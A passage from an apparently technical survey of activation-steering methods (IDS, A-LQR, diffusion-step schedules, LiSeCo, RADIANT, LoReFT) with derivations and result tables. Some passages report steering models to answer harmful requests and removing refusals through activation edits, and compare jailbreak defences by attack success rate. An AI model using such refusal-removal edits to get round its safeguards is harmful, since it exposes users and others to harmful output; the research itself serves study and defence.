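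$$\max\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad (e + tq)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(e + tq) \le \varepsilon^2.$$

The left-hand side is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a group relative to the group's spread in each direction. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the distance within which 95% of the target group lies. Multiplying out gives a quadratic inequality, $at^2 + bt + c \le 0$, with

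$$a = q^\top\Sigma^{-1}q, \qquad b = 2\,q^\top\Sigma^{-1}e, \qquad c = e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e - \varepsilon^2,$$

and the largest allowed strength is its larger root:

$$t^* = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a}.$$

If the expression under the root is negative, no strength brings the activation within the limit. The method then uses $t = -b/2a$, which brings the activation as close to the limit as possible.

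Suppose the target group has mean $(3,0)$ and variance 1 in every direction, the limit on distance from the mean is 2, and the steering vector is $(1,0)$. For an activation at $(0,1)$, the equation for the steering strength $t$ is $t^2 - 6t + 6 = 0$, with roots 1.27 and 4.73. A strength of 1.27 is enough to bring the activation into the group, but IDS uses 4.73, which carries it past the mean to the far side. IDS would even push an activation already at the mean, with strength 2.

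COAST and IDS also differ in which directions they treat as more damaging. Suppose activations have mean zero and a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. COAST counts a unit move in the first direction as four times as damaging as one in the second, because the model uses the first direction more. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the move in the first direction is only a quarter as large, because activations often vary that much there anyway. The measure of push that Meek and colleagues used to compare capping with addition also gives less weight to directions in which activations vary more. No experiment has yet compared how well the two measures predict lost ability.

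### Results of in-distribution steering

Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, comparing it with a fixed difference-of-means vector and with MERA. Their version of MERA is the half-space projection, which sets a minimum for the score $v^\top x$, whereas IDS limits distance.

On seven datasets that required a one-token answer, IDS had the best average result for five of the six models. For longer texts, the researchers steered the models towards three behaviours and used GPT-4.1 to judge the outputs. The table shows their published results averaged over the six models, with perplexity in brackets. A positive score is the share that steering changed among answers lacking the behaviour, and a negative score is the share it spoiled among answers that had the behaviour.

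| Behaviour | IDS | MERA | Fixed vector, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing plausible details | 0.25 (4.5) | 0.27 (4.8) | 0.06 (4.2) |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 0.52 (3.9) | 0.49 (3.7) | 0.05 (3.6) |
| Answering harmful requests | 0.86 (5.8) | −0.22 (14.5) | 0.84 (5.1) |

IDS and the half-space projection do about equally well on the first two behaviours. On the third, the projection often reduces the text to fragments, and the fixed vector matches IDS at a lower perplexity. The projection may have failed because of its threshold, which the researchers calibrated on spam messages and then used everywhere. They also tried the fixed vector only at strengths of 1 and 1.5. The results are good evidence that IDS can set the strength without tuning for each task, but a well-tuned projection or fixed vector might do as well.

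The distance limit also ignores the directions that account for the other 60% of the variance, although the steering vector can move the activation along them too. Steering Gemma-2-2B worked best when the limit covered 30 to 42% of the variance. Vogels and colleagues explain that covering more did not help because distances become unreliable in many dimensions. Steering that model also worked slightly better with a looser limit, so activations somewhat outside the target group's usual range could still produce the behaviour.

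## Edits spread over layers and generation steps

Most of the methods described so far choose the edit at one layer without considering how later layers will change it. LiSeCo's layer-by-layer relaxation is one example, and *Controllable AI* (2026) describes coordination across layers as the natural next step for it. Planning ahead requires a model of how an edit changes later activations. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, build one by treating each layer as approximately linear, and call their method Activation-LQR (A-LQR). Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, instead plan across generation steps, for models that refine a whole text in many steps.

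### Linearising the layers

A-LQR edits the activation of the last token after every layer:

$$x_{l+1} = f_{l+1}(x_l) + \theta_l.$$

As a reference run, the researchers take the average activation $\bar x_l$ at each layer over prompts with the desired attribute, such as harmless ones. Let $e_l = x_l - \bar x_l$ be the current deviation from that run, and let $A_l$ be the layer's Jacobian at $\bar x_l$, the matrix of its partial derivatives. For small deviations,

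$$e_{l+1} \approx A_l e_l + \theta_l.$$

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool of control engineering since the 1960s, chooses all the edits for such a system together. It minimises

$$e_L^\top Q_L e_L + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\big(e_l^\top Q_l e_l + \theta_l^\top R_l \theta_l\big),$$

where the matrices $Q_l$ penalise deviations and the matrices $R_l$ penalise edits. The solution works backwards from the last layer. It starts with $S_L = Q_L$ and computes, for each earlier layer,

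$$K_l = (S_{l+1} + R_l)^{-1} S_{l+1} A_l, \qquad S_l = Q_l + A_l^\top S_{l+1}(A_l - K_l).$$

The best edit is $\theta_l = -K_l e_l$, where the matrices $K_l$ are called feedback gains. The part of the objective from layer $l$ onwards then has its minimum value, $e_l^\top S_l e_l$. The layer equations are linear and the objective is convex, so these edits are optimal for the approximate model, though not necessarily for the real one.

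Suppose each activation is a single number, the deviation starts at 1, and two successive layers each double it. Without edits, it ends at 4. If only the edits and the final deviation are penalized, each with a weight of 1, the gains are $4/3$ for the first edit and 1 for the second. The edits are then $-1.33$ and $-0.67$, and the final deviation is $0.67$. The first edit is larger because the next layer doubles its effect.

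The gains also let later edits correct errors during the run. In the example, the deviation before the second edit should be $0.67$. If it is $1$ because the linear approximation was slightly wrong, the second edit becomes $-1$ instead of $-0.67$.

### Tracking a feature at run time

Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once, before generation. They also compute the difference $d_l$ between the mean activations of desirable and undesirable prompts, and rescale it to a direction $v_l$ of length 1. The target for the component along $v_l$ is $\tau_l = \kappa\|d_l\|$, where the user chooses the strength $\kappa$. At each layer and for each new token, the edit is

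$$\theta_l = (\tau_l - v_l^\top x_l)\,K_l v_l.$$

The expression in brackets is the current distance from the target. Without $K_l$, the edit would be the shortest move to the target, and its formula would be the one Ogasawara and colleagues use for a single trait.

The edit is zero only if the activation is exactly at the target. An activation already past the target gets an edit of the opposite sign, whereas LiSeCo would leave it unchanged.

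The run-time rule also differs from the LQR plan, in which each edit depends on the whole deviation. In A-LQR, each edit depends only on the part of the deviation along $v_l$, so the rule does not account for other parts of the activation that later layers may turn into the feature.

Since $K_l$ and $v_l$ are fixed, their product $K_l v_l$ is a fixed vector. A-LQR therefore steers each layer along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the current error. The researchers store the full gain matrices, which take 2 gigabytes for Llama-3-8B. Storing only $K_l v_l$ would reduce the storage per layer from about 17 million numbers to 4,096.

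### A penalty instead of a constraint

The LQR cost does not require the activation to reach its target. If the penalty on the final deviation in the example is $q$ instead of 1, the final deviation is $4/(1+5q)$, which falls to about $0.08$ for $q = 10$ but is never zero. A hard constraint would make it zero, with edits of $-1.6$ and $-0.8$. A-LQR therefore has no feasible set that the edited activation is guaranteed to enter.

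In experiments with the strongest target, raising $Q$ far enough reduced the toxicity rate to zero, but the text became incoherent. Enforcing that target exactly would probably also have made the text incoherent, although a hard constraint with a milder target might not have.

In place of a guarantee of feasibility, Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on the deviation:

$$\|e_l\| \le \|\Phi_{l,1}\|\,\|e_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{l-1}\|\Phi_{l,i+1}\|\Big(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac{C_i}{2}\|e_i\|^2\Big).$$

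Here $\Phi_{l,i}$ is the product of the matrices $A - K$ from layer $i$ up to layer $l$, and measures how much of an earlier deviation survives the corrections. The term $\varepsilon_i$ arises because average activations do not form a real run of the model, and $C_i$ bounds the curvature that the linear approximation ignores. If the corrections shrink deviations quickly enough, errors from early layers fade. A similar bound applies to the distance from the feature's target.

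The bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but it is not a worst-case guarantee because the researchers estimated $C_i$ from the largest curvature they observed in sampled runs. The bound also applies to a controller that responds to the whole deviation. It became looser with Japanese or adversarial prompts, though the actual errors stayed stable.

### Evidence that layers are locally linear

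A-LQR can reuse one set of gains only if a layer's Jacobian is similar from prompt to prompt. To test this, the researchers computed 50 Jacobians per layer for Gemma-2-2B and compared the output directions that each amplifies most, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but only about 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts about a single topic. Three other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where edits for sentiment and toxicity tend to work best.

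We cannot infer from similar Jacobians how far an activation can move before the linear approximation fails. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured the approximation's error more directly and found it was about 5% for small perturbations. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that the ordinary Jacobian is only a local approximation, unlike a linear map built to reproduce the output for one particular input.

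*FishBack* (2026) offers some support for reusing a Jacobian within one run, but not across different prompts. Its method keeps one Jacobian for 30 steering steps. This was more accurate than estimating a new one at every step, because the repeated estimates added more error than the outdated Jacobian did. It also took about 1/30 of the computation.

### Steering results

Skifstad and colleagues tested A-LQR on eight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They also built a simpler controller, Setpoint-PID (S-PID), which uses the same targets but no Jacobians. It sets each edit from the current error, the accumulated error and the change in error between layers. Comparing S-PID with A-LQR gives the best indication of what planning adds. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on 1,000 prompts, averaged over five runs, and the perplexity.

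| Model | Toxic, unedited | Toxic, S-PID | Toxic, A-LQR | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, S-PID | Perplexity, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 8.9 | 192.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 9.0 | 375.9 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
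| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | 2.32 | 1.12 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

A-LQR had the lowest or tied-lowest toxicity on every model except Qwen-2.5-3B, where a version of AcT that only shifts the mean reached 0.04% at a similar perplexity. S-PID ruined the text of two small models. On the other six, its outputs were more toxic than A-LQR's but usually had slightly lower perplexity.

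The researchers also varied the strength on six models, using only highly toxic prompts. At the same setting, S-PID removed more toxicity. With $\kappa = 1$ on Llama-3-8B, it cut the toxic share from 39.7% to 2.7%, while A-LQR cut it to 13.2%. This would be expected if A-LQR's penalty stops it short of the target. Comparing the two at similar levels of toxicity is fairer. At the lowest levels, A-LQR kept the wording more varied on four models, but S-PID did so on both Gemma models. Skifstad and colleagues conclude that planning helps mainly when the target is extreme.

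Planning brought larger gains on truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, A-LQR beat S-PID on six of seven models, by 0.6 to 14.8 points of True*Info. On Qwen-2.5-32B, True*Info rose from 55.3 to 84.7, but MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. The researchers computed the directions from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format and tested the models on its open-ended format. Both formats use the same questions, so the scores may overstate the improvement on new questions.

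A-LQR can also track several features at once by adding their edits. With targets for both football and church, the share of Llama-3-8B's stories that mentioned football rose from 14% at the weakest setting to 90% at the strongest, and the share that mentioned church rose from 2% to 62%.

Reaching the target did not always produce the intended behaviour. In an experiment on removing refusals, Gemma-2-9B stopped refusing harmful requests but fulfilled only 14% of them. Editing every token position instead of only the last raised this to 77%. The researchers suggest that the model represents not refusing differently from complying.

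A-LQR slowed generation by 23 to 32% on the five models with complete figures. S-PID slowed it by almost as much, so the planned gains seem to add little delay. The experiments do not include LiSeCo, so they do not show how much joint planning improves on projecting at each layer separately.

### A required total effect

A linear model of the layers can also be used to meet a hard constraint. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) fixes a target change in a concept's final score and finds the edits across layers that achieve it with the least energy, the sum of their squared sizes. Each layer's edit is proportional to how strongly an edit at that layer affects the final score. On GPT-2 large, this schedule needed the least energy or tied for the least at every target. Editing all layers equally was usually the closest alternative, while editing only the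 last layer often took about ten times as much energy. Lower energy does not by itself mean that the text was better.

*Mean-field Token Steering* (2026) extends the idea of minimum effort to whole distributions of tokens. Its feedback rule moves the tokens from one distribution to another across the model's layers, though so far only in simple numerical tests.

### Allocating edits over time

A-LQR plans for one token at a time, without accounting for how its edits will affect later tokens. Zhou and colleagues plan over generation steps, but for discrete diffusion language models, which start from masked or random text and refine all positions in parallel. Their experiments use 64 to 1,024 steps.

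Attributes form at different times during generation. In MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters, topic features were half developed after 2% of the steps, while sentiment features reached that point after 23%. An edit of constant strength is therefore applied at many steps where the attribute is hardly changing.

Let $\alpha_t \ge 0$ be the strength of the edit at step $t$, and suppose that one unit of strength moves the attribute by $s_t$. The cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the edited and unedited models, which measures how much the edits disrupt the generation process. It adds up over steps, and for small edits each step contributes about $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$. The problem is then

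$$\min_{\alpha_t \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\sum_t c_t\alpha_t^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t s_t\alpha_t \ge E,$$

where $E$ is the required total effect. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for this requirement and $\nu_t$ for the condition $\alpha_t \ge 0$, stationarity reads

$$c_t\alpha_t = \lambda s_t + \nu_t.$$

If $\lambda$ were zero, complementary slackness would force every $\alpha_t$ to be zero, and the edits would have no effect. So $\lambda$ is positive and the requirement binds. Every step with a positive effect then has a positive strength, which makes its $\nu_t$ zero. The solution is

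$$\alpha_t = \lambda\,\frac{s_t}{c_t}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{E}{\sum_j s_j^2/c_j}.$$

Each step's strength is proportional to its effect divided by its penalty weight. This is the half-space projection with a weighted penalty, applied to steps instead of the coordinates of an activation.

Suppose two steps have effects of 2 and 1 per unit of strength, both have a unit cost of 1, and the required total effect is 5. Then $\lambda = 5/(4+1) = 1$, so the best strengths are 2 and 1, and the cost is $\tfrac12(4+1) = 2.5$. Equal strengths of $5/3$ would also reach the total, but at a cost of $2.78$. If the first step's unit cost were 4 instead, the best strengths would be 1.25 and 2.5, so the more effective step would get the weaker edit.

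In general, equal strengths cost more than the optimum by a factor of

$$\frac{\big(\sum_t s_t^2/c_t\big)\big(\sum_t c_t\big)}{\big(\sum_t s_t\big)^2},$$

which is $1.11$ in the original example. The factor is 1 if every step has the same ratio of effect to cost. If only one of 100 equally costly steps had any effect, it would be 100.

### Replacing the effects and costs

Zhou and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few out of thousands of learned features. In each layer, they choose the 20 features that best separate texts with the attribute from texts without it. They do not measure $s_t$, which would require gradients from an attribute scorer back through all the remaining steps, or $c_t$, which would require the model's Jacobians.

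They then generate 5,000 texts without edits, keep those that a classifier confidently recognises as having the attribute, and divide the generation process into blocks. Each block's weight depends on how much the chosen features grow during it, and the block with the most growth gets a weight of 1. The edit at each step is its block's weight times an overall strength, which the researchers vary from 1 to 20.

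This schedule assumes that feature growth indicates the effect of an edit and that the costs change little over time. Zhou and colleagues call these assumptions plausible but unverified. If feature growth is a poor indicator, the schedule can do worse than no schedule. In the example, reversing the weights would require strengths of 1.25 and 2.5, at a cost of 3.91.

The theory also assumes that the edits are small and their effects add up, but an early edit changes the text on which later ones act. The KKT solution inspires the shape of the schedule, but the researchers choose the overall strength by trial instead of enforcing the required total $E$.

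### Results on diffusion models

The table compares the adaptive schedule with constant strength, with results averaged over sentiment, topic and style. The attribute score is a classifier's average confidence, in percent, and a judge model rated fluency from 1 to 5. For each method, the researchers chose the strength with the highest attribute score among those that met minimum quality standards.

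| Model (parameters) | Attribute, constant | Attribute, adaptive | Perplexity, constant | Perplexity, adaptive | Fluency, constant | Fluency, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM (124M) | 89.5 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 59.7 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD (124M) | 97.7 | 89.1 | 83.8 | 48.9 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA (8B) | 95.0 | 84.8 | 35.2 | 5.5 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| DREAM (7B) | 99.5 | 98.8 | 35.8 | 20.8 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

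The adaptive schedule improved quality on MDLM and DREAM with almost no loss of control, but it lowered the attribute score by 9 to 10 points on SEDD and LLaDA. Perplexity is unreliable for LLaDA because strong edits make its text repetitive, so fluency is the better measure there.

The adaptive schedule had better quality in 82.2% of comparisons when Zhou and colleagues matched the methods by attribute score, but a higher attribute score in only 46.7% when they matched them by quality. A better allocation of edits should do better on both measures, though ties between attribute scores near 100% may account for some of the difference. Compared with constant edits made only at the steps where the attribute mainly forms, the adaptive schedule had better quality in 71.5% of comparisons at matched attribute scores. Much of the benefit may therefore come from not editing the other steps.

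The theory predicts larger gains for attributes that form within fewer steps, and the ranking of the three attributes matched this prediction in three of the four models. But the researchers compared the schedules at the same overall strength. Since no weight exceeds 1, a more concentrated schedule edits less in total and should disturb the text less even if its timing is poor.

The adaptive schedule was easier to tune. Using one strength for all seven attribute combinations lowered its average attribute score by 0.2 to 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 to 9.2 for constant edits. It also changed other attributes less. On MDLM, they shifted by up to 33 percentage points, compared with 57 for constant edits.

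The schedule helped least on DREAM, where all three attributes form in the last quarter of the process. When it controlled several attributes at once, average fluency there was 1.34, lower than the 1.69 for constant edits. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) tested a schedule on the same model that adapts when tokens become final instead of how strongly to edit. This schedule improved both sentiment control and perplexity in only two of nine settings, compared with fixed schedules using the same amount of computation.

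## Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A user who wants Spanish text or more truthful answers can also ask for them in the prompt or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the desired text). Few experiments compare constrained activation edits with either alternative, and some of these comparisons vary other factors besides the method.

### LiSeCo and prompted models

Cheng and Amo Alonso compared LiSeCo, which keeps a probe's score within a chosen range, with prompting on all three of their attributes. For toxicity and sentiment, they prompted the model to avoid harmful or negative content and then continue the text. For language, they used the prompt "Please continue the following text in Spanish", followed by a request to write nothing else.

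On prompts that would otherwise have led to English text, LiSeCo produced Spanish more reliably than prompting did, and with lower perplexity. It also did better than prompting on both measures at reducing negative sentiment. For toxicity, the researchers claim only that LiSeCo is competitive. When the unedited text was already acceptable, prompting made it less natural, while LiSeCo left its naturalness nearly unchanged. The researchers published these results as plots, without a table of the numbers.

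LiSeCo edited base models, which have learned only to continue text, but the prompts went to instruction-tuned versions, which are fine-tuned to follow requests. The Mistral models also had different version numbers, v0.1 for the edited model and v0.2 for the prompted one. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of prompting and instruction tuning.

Instruction tuning could distort both the attribute score and perplexity. It usually makes a model less toxic before anyone adds a prompt, which would favour prompting on the attribute score. But an instruction-tuned model may reply to a text instead of continuing it, which can raise perplexity. Although the prompt asked for positivity, the prompted Mistral, given the opening about "the most unbelievable stories", told of a man found dead in a hot tub full of jelly beans. Its text began with a stray quotation mark and ended with the label "Response:".

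Separating the two effects would require applying LiSeCo to the instruction-tuned models as well, and running those models without a safety prompt. The researchers also tuned LiSeCo more than the prompts. The plots show LiSeCo at its best setting, but the researchers used a single prompt for toxicity and sentiment and another for language, and they report no search for better wording.

### Choosing the output language without a prompt

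Michaelov and colleagues tested LiSeCo's control over language in more detail. They gave a model the beginning of a short story in one language and edited its activations so that it would write the ending in another. They deliberately did not tell the model to switch languages, because they wanted to measure the edit separately from the model's ability to follow instructions. They acknowledge that their evidence does not cover tasks that explicitly request the target language. The study therefore shows how LiSeCo compares with other activation edits, but not whether a simple request would have worked better.

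Its measure of success is stricter than a language classifier alone. An ending counts only if it passes three tests:

1. A classifier identifies it as the target language.
2. Its meaning is closer to the story's plausible ending than to an implausible one.
3. Its log-perplexity is at most two standard deviations above the average for text that the unedited model writes in that language.

For the third test, the researchers used a model that counts short word sequences, because a neural model can give repetitive text a low perplexity.

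The main experiment tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on switching between English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, in all twelve directions. LiSeCo did better than a fixed difference-of-means vector on five models and worse on two, EuroLLM and Gemma 3, with no clear difference on Qwen 3. It could make every model write English, but the only other successful switch with EuroLLM was from English to Spanish.

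LiSeCo also needed less tuning. One limit for all eight models was enough to beat the fixed vector on the same five models, even though the researchers had chosen the best layer for the vector separately for each model. That limit was a probability of $10^{-8}$, the strictest they tried. A probe trained on about a thousand sentences per language cannot give a meaningful estimate of such a small probability. In practice, the limit works as a strength setting. Tightening it from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ moves the target for the probe's output from $-9.2$ to $-18.4$, twice as far from the decision boundary. (The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign for this target, so a limit of 0.1 would produce a score of 0.9.)

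### Prompting and editing the same model

The experiments with RADIANT, which moves activations to where a probe would accept nearly all of them, avoid the main problem with the LiSeCo comparison. Nguyen and colleagues tested prompting and editing on the same models, both separately and together. They used few-shot prompting, with 50 examples in the prompt. The table shows True*Info on TruthfulQA, with the percentage of true answers in brackets.

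| Model | Unedited | 50-shot prompt | RADIANT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 19.20 (21.91) | 21.82 (27.30) | 30.18 (38.73) | 35.36 (40.41) |
| Gemma-2B | 31.00 (51.23) | 34.92 (42.23) | 35.62 (59.62) | 56.14 (64.71) |
| LLaMA-7B | 21.15 (22.16) | 36.13 (39.78) | 40.36 (44.48) | 49.31 (57.43) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.88 (44.18) | 36.32 (39.78) | 37.78 (50.82) | 44.09 (52.02) |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 51.87 (59.86) | 55.97 (58.63) | 63.68 (74.20) | 64.68 (67.75) |

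RADIANT has the higher combined score on all five models. With 817 questions, though, the standard error of each score is roughly 1.7 points, so the differences on Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B could be due to chance. The Llama 3 figures may also contain a copying error. The share of true answers with the prompt is 39.78% on both LLaMA-7B and Llama 3 8B, and three of the four published scores for the prompt combined with ITI are identical on the two models.

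Combining the prompt with RADIANT gave the highest True*Info on every model. The benefit does not depend on RADIANT's constraint, since combining the prompt with LITO, another activation edit, scored 49.05 on LLaMA-7B.

On Llama 2 13B chat, adding the prompt to RADIANT lowered the share of true answers from 74.20% to 67.75%. True*Info still rose by a point because the share of informative answers, calculated by dividing True*Info by the share of true answers, rose from 86% to 95%. The prompt also raised the share of informative answers from the unedited model, from 87% to 95%, while the share of true answers fell slightly. The examples in the prompt seem to make this model more likely to give a definite answer when it would otherwise have given a safe but uninformative one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does.

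Prompting does better than RADIANT, however, when the model selects from a list of answers instead of writing its own. LLaMA-7B gave the highest probability to the correct answer 34.03% of the time with the prompt, compared with 30.91% with RADIANT. Prompting scored higher on this measure for all five models, though by only 0.2 points for GPT-2 large. Again, using both methods was better than using either alone.

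The researchers searched for good RADIANT settings but took the prompt from earlier work. Overall, the results favour RADIANT for written answers, the 50-shot prompt for multiple choice, and the combination where the user can apply both.

### Defences against attacks

Chen and colleagues compared SaP, which steers activations towards a learned safe region, with three defences that they describe as prompt-based, though only the first is prompting in the ordinary sense. Self Reminder adds a reminder to the user's message that the model should behave responsibly. Response Check examines the finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if it looks harmful. SmoothLLM runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the message and goes with the majority.

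The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the same nine kinds of attack as before.

| Defence | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.92 | 55.77 | 27.57 |
| SaP | 0.26 | 3.25 | 11.81 |
| Self Reminder | 0.70 | 18.59 | 18.76 |
| Response Check | 2.80 | 16.92 | 28.62 |
| SmoothLLM | 5.79 | 34.61 | 17.28 |

SaP has the lowest average on every model. On Llama2, a single reminder in the prompt does almost as well. The difference is much larger on Ministral, but SaP had an advantage there because its training data included examples of three of the attacks, while the other defences were not trained on any.

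A fairer comparison leaves those three out. On five of the remaining six attacks, the average success rate on Ministral was 41.0% with no defence, 6.5% with Self Reminder, 6.6% with Response Check and 1.7% with SaP. The sixth, which adapts to the model, succeeded 97% of the time with no defence or with Response Check, 90% with Self Reminder and 14% with SaP. SaP's lead therefore also holds on unfamiliar attacks, though some of it may come from the incoherent text Ministral produced under attack with SaP.

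Differences in how the researchers ran the test probably explain why both models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with Response Check or SmoothLLM than with no defence. Ministral scored 65.1% instead of 63.4%, and Qwen2 scored 55.4% instead of 52.7%, but checking answers for harm should not improve a model's knowledge. The same differences could also explain why Response Check appears to make Qwen2 slightly more vulnerable than no defence.

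Self Reminder lowered the MMLU scores of both Ministral and Qwen2 to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The reminder probably disrupted the answer format so that both models gave the same letter every time, since two different models are unlikely to lose the same amount of knowledge. The prompt still hurt performance on this test, but the result is not evidence that reminders make models less knowledgeable.

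### Fine-tuning

LoFiT (Localized Fine-Tuning on LLM Representations) has the best truthfulness scores in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. It selects the attention heads that matter most for a task, trains a vector for each by gradient descent, and adds these vectors to the heads' outputs during generation. The table compares True*Info and the models' next-token prediction loss, where lower loss is better.

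| Model | True*Info, RADIANT | True*Info, LoFiT | True*Info, both | Loss, unedited | Loss, RADIANT | Loss, LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.36 | 59.48 | 61.50 | 2.13 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.78 | 68.80 | 71.47 | 2.38 | 2.48 | 3.27 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 63.68 | 66.35 | 69.63 | 2.31 | 2.35 | 2.52 |

LoFiT scores much higher than RADIANT on the first two models and slightly higher on the third. Adding RADIANT to LoFiT raises the score by 2 to 3 points, whereas adding ITI raises it by 1.4 points on LLaMA-7B and lowers it by up to 1.2 points on the others.

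LoFiT counts as fine-tuning, but it learns a set of fixed steering vectors, so its success is not evidence that changing weights works better than editing activations. It suggests that how researchers choose an edit matters more than whether the edit adapts to each activation. RADIANT computes its edits to satisfy a probe, while LoFiT trains its vectors directly on the task.

LoFiT's higher scores came with a larger increase in prediction loss. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the loss by 0.89, which more than doubles perplexity, compared with 0.10 for RADIANT. Some of this increase may not be damage, because a model adapted to short, careful answers will predict other kinds of text less well. Prompting leaves the measured loss unchanged because a prompt does not alter the model, so these measurements do not show how fluent the prompted answers are.

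Nguyen and colleagues also compared RADIANT with supervised fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights so that it gives the desired answers. They only had the computing resources to do this for GPT-2 large, the smallest model they used.

| GPT-2 large | True*Info | True (%) | Correct choice (%) | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 19.20 | 21.91 | 23.57 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.16 | 38.28 | 35.70 | 0.46 |
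| RADIANT | 30.18 | 38.73 | 25.14 | 0.12 |
| RADIANT and 50-shot prompt | 35.36 | 40.41 | 26.18 | 0.16 |

The last column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the change. The researchers note that RADIANT with the prompt surpasses fine-tuning on True*Info, but the 0.2-point difference is too small to matter. On multiple choice, fine-tuning is ahead by more than nine points. RADIANT's clearer advantage is that it reaches a similar share of true answers while changing the model's predictions about a quarter as much. The comparison used only one small model, so we can infer little about how the two methods would compare on current models.

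RADIANT outperformed general instruction tuning on LLaMA-7B. The original model scored 40.36 on True*Info with RADIANT, while Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 30.39 and 38.24. Adding RADIANT to these two models raised their scores to 44.51 and 54.87. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, a newer instruction-tuned model, RADIANT raised both truthfulness scores by only 1 to 2 points.

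DExperts, a method based on fine-tuning, clearly reduces toxicity more than RADIANT does. It adjusts the main model's predictions using one model fine-tuned on non-toxic text and another fine-tuned on toxic text. With DExperts, 2% of prompts had a toxic continuation, compared with 9% for RADIANT, at almost the same perplexity (27.2 and 27.1). DExperts needs no access to activations, but it has to run the additional models during generation. DAPT, which continues GPT-2 large's training on suitable text, matched RADIANT's 9% but had a higher perplexity of 30.3.

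### LoReFT and learned constraints

Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT), which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in *ReFT* (2024), combines fine-tuning with the mathematics of constrained edits. It leaves the model's weights as they are and uses gradient descent to learn two matrices, $R$ and $W$, and a vector $b$, so that the edited model gives the desired outputs. The edit is

$$\theta = R^\top(Wx + b - Rx),$$

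where the rows of $R$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so that $RR^\top = I$. According to Cheng and Amo Alonso, LoReFT applies this edit only to the activations of the prompt, whereas LiSeCo checks each new token.

This is the minimum-norm edit for the constraint $R(x+\theta) = Wx + b$, which sets the components of the edited activation along the rows of $R$ to the target $Wx+b$. Besides the argument from stationarity, there is a short geometric proof. Because $RR^\top = I$, the edit satisfies the constraint. If $\theta'$ is another edit that satisfies it, then $R(\theta'-\theta) = 0$. Since $\theta$ is a combination of the rows of $R$, it is perpendicular to the difference $\theta'-\theta$, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

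$$\|\theta'\|^2 = \|\theta\|^2 + \|\theta'-\theta\|^2.$$

Suppose $x = (4,2)$, $R = (1,0)$, $W = (0.5, 0)$ and $b = -1$. The target for the first coordinate is $0.5 \times 4 - 1 = 1$, so the edit is $(-3,0)$. The edit $(-3,2)$ would also reach the target, but it is longer because it needlessly changes the second coordinate.

The proof takes the constraint as given. If training had produced $b = 9$ instead, the target would be 11 and the shortest edit that satisfies the constraint would be $(7,0)$, in the opposite direction. At most one of these two targets can be right for a given attribute, and the length of the edit does not show which. The LoReFT formula also does not penalise distant targets, so the shortest edit may still be very long.

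The minimum-norm property hardly restricts the edit. For any steering vector $v$, even a random one, setting $R = W = v^\top/\|v\|$ and $b = \|v\|$ in the LoReFT formula gives $\theta = v$ for every activation. A fixed steering vector is therefore also a minimum-norm edit, under the constraint that the activation's component along $v$ must increase by $\|v\|$. The minimum-norm result is more informative for LiSeCo, because its constraint comes from a probe that researchers can test on labelled texts before computing any edit. In LoReFT, the constraint and the edit come from the same training, so researchers have to judge the constraint by the text the edited model writes.

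### A broader test

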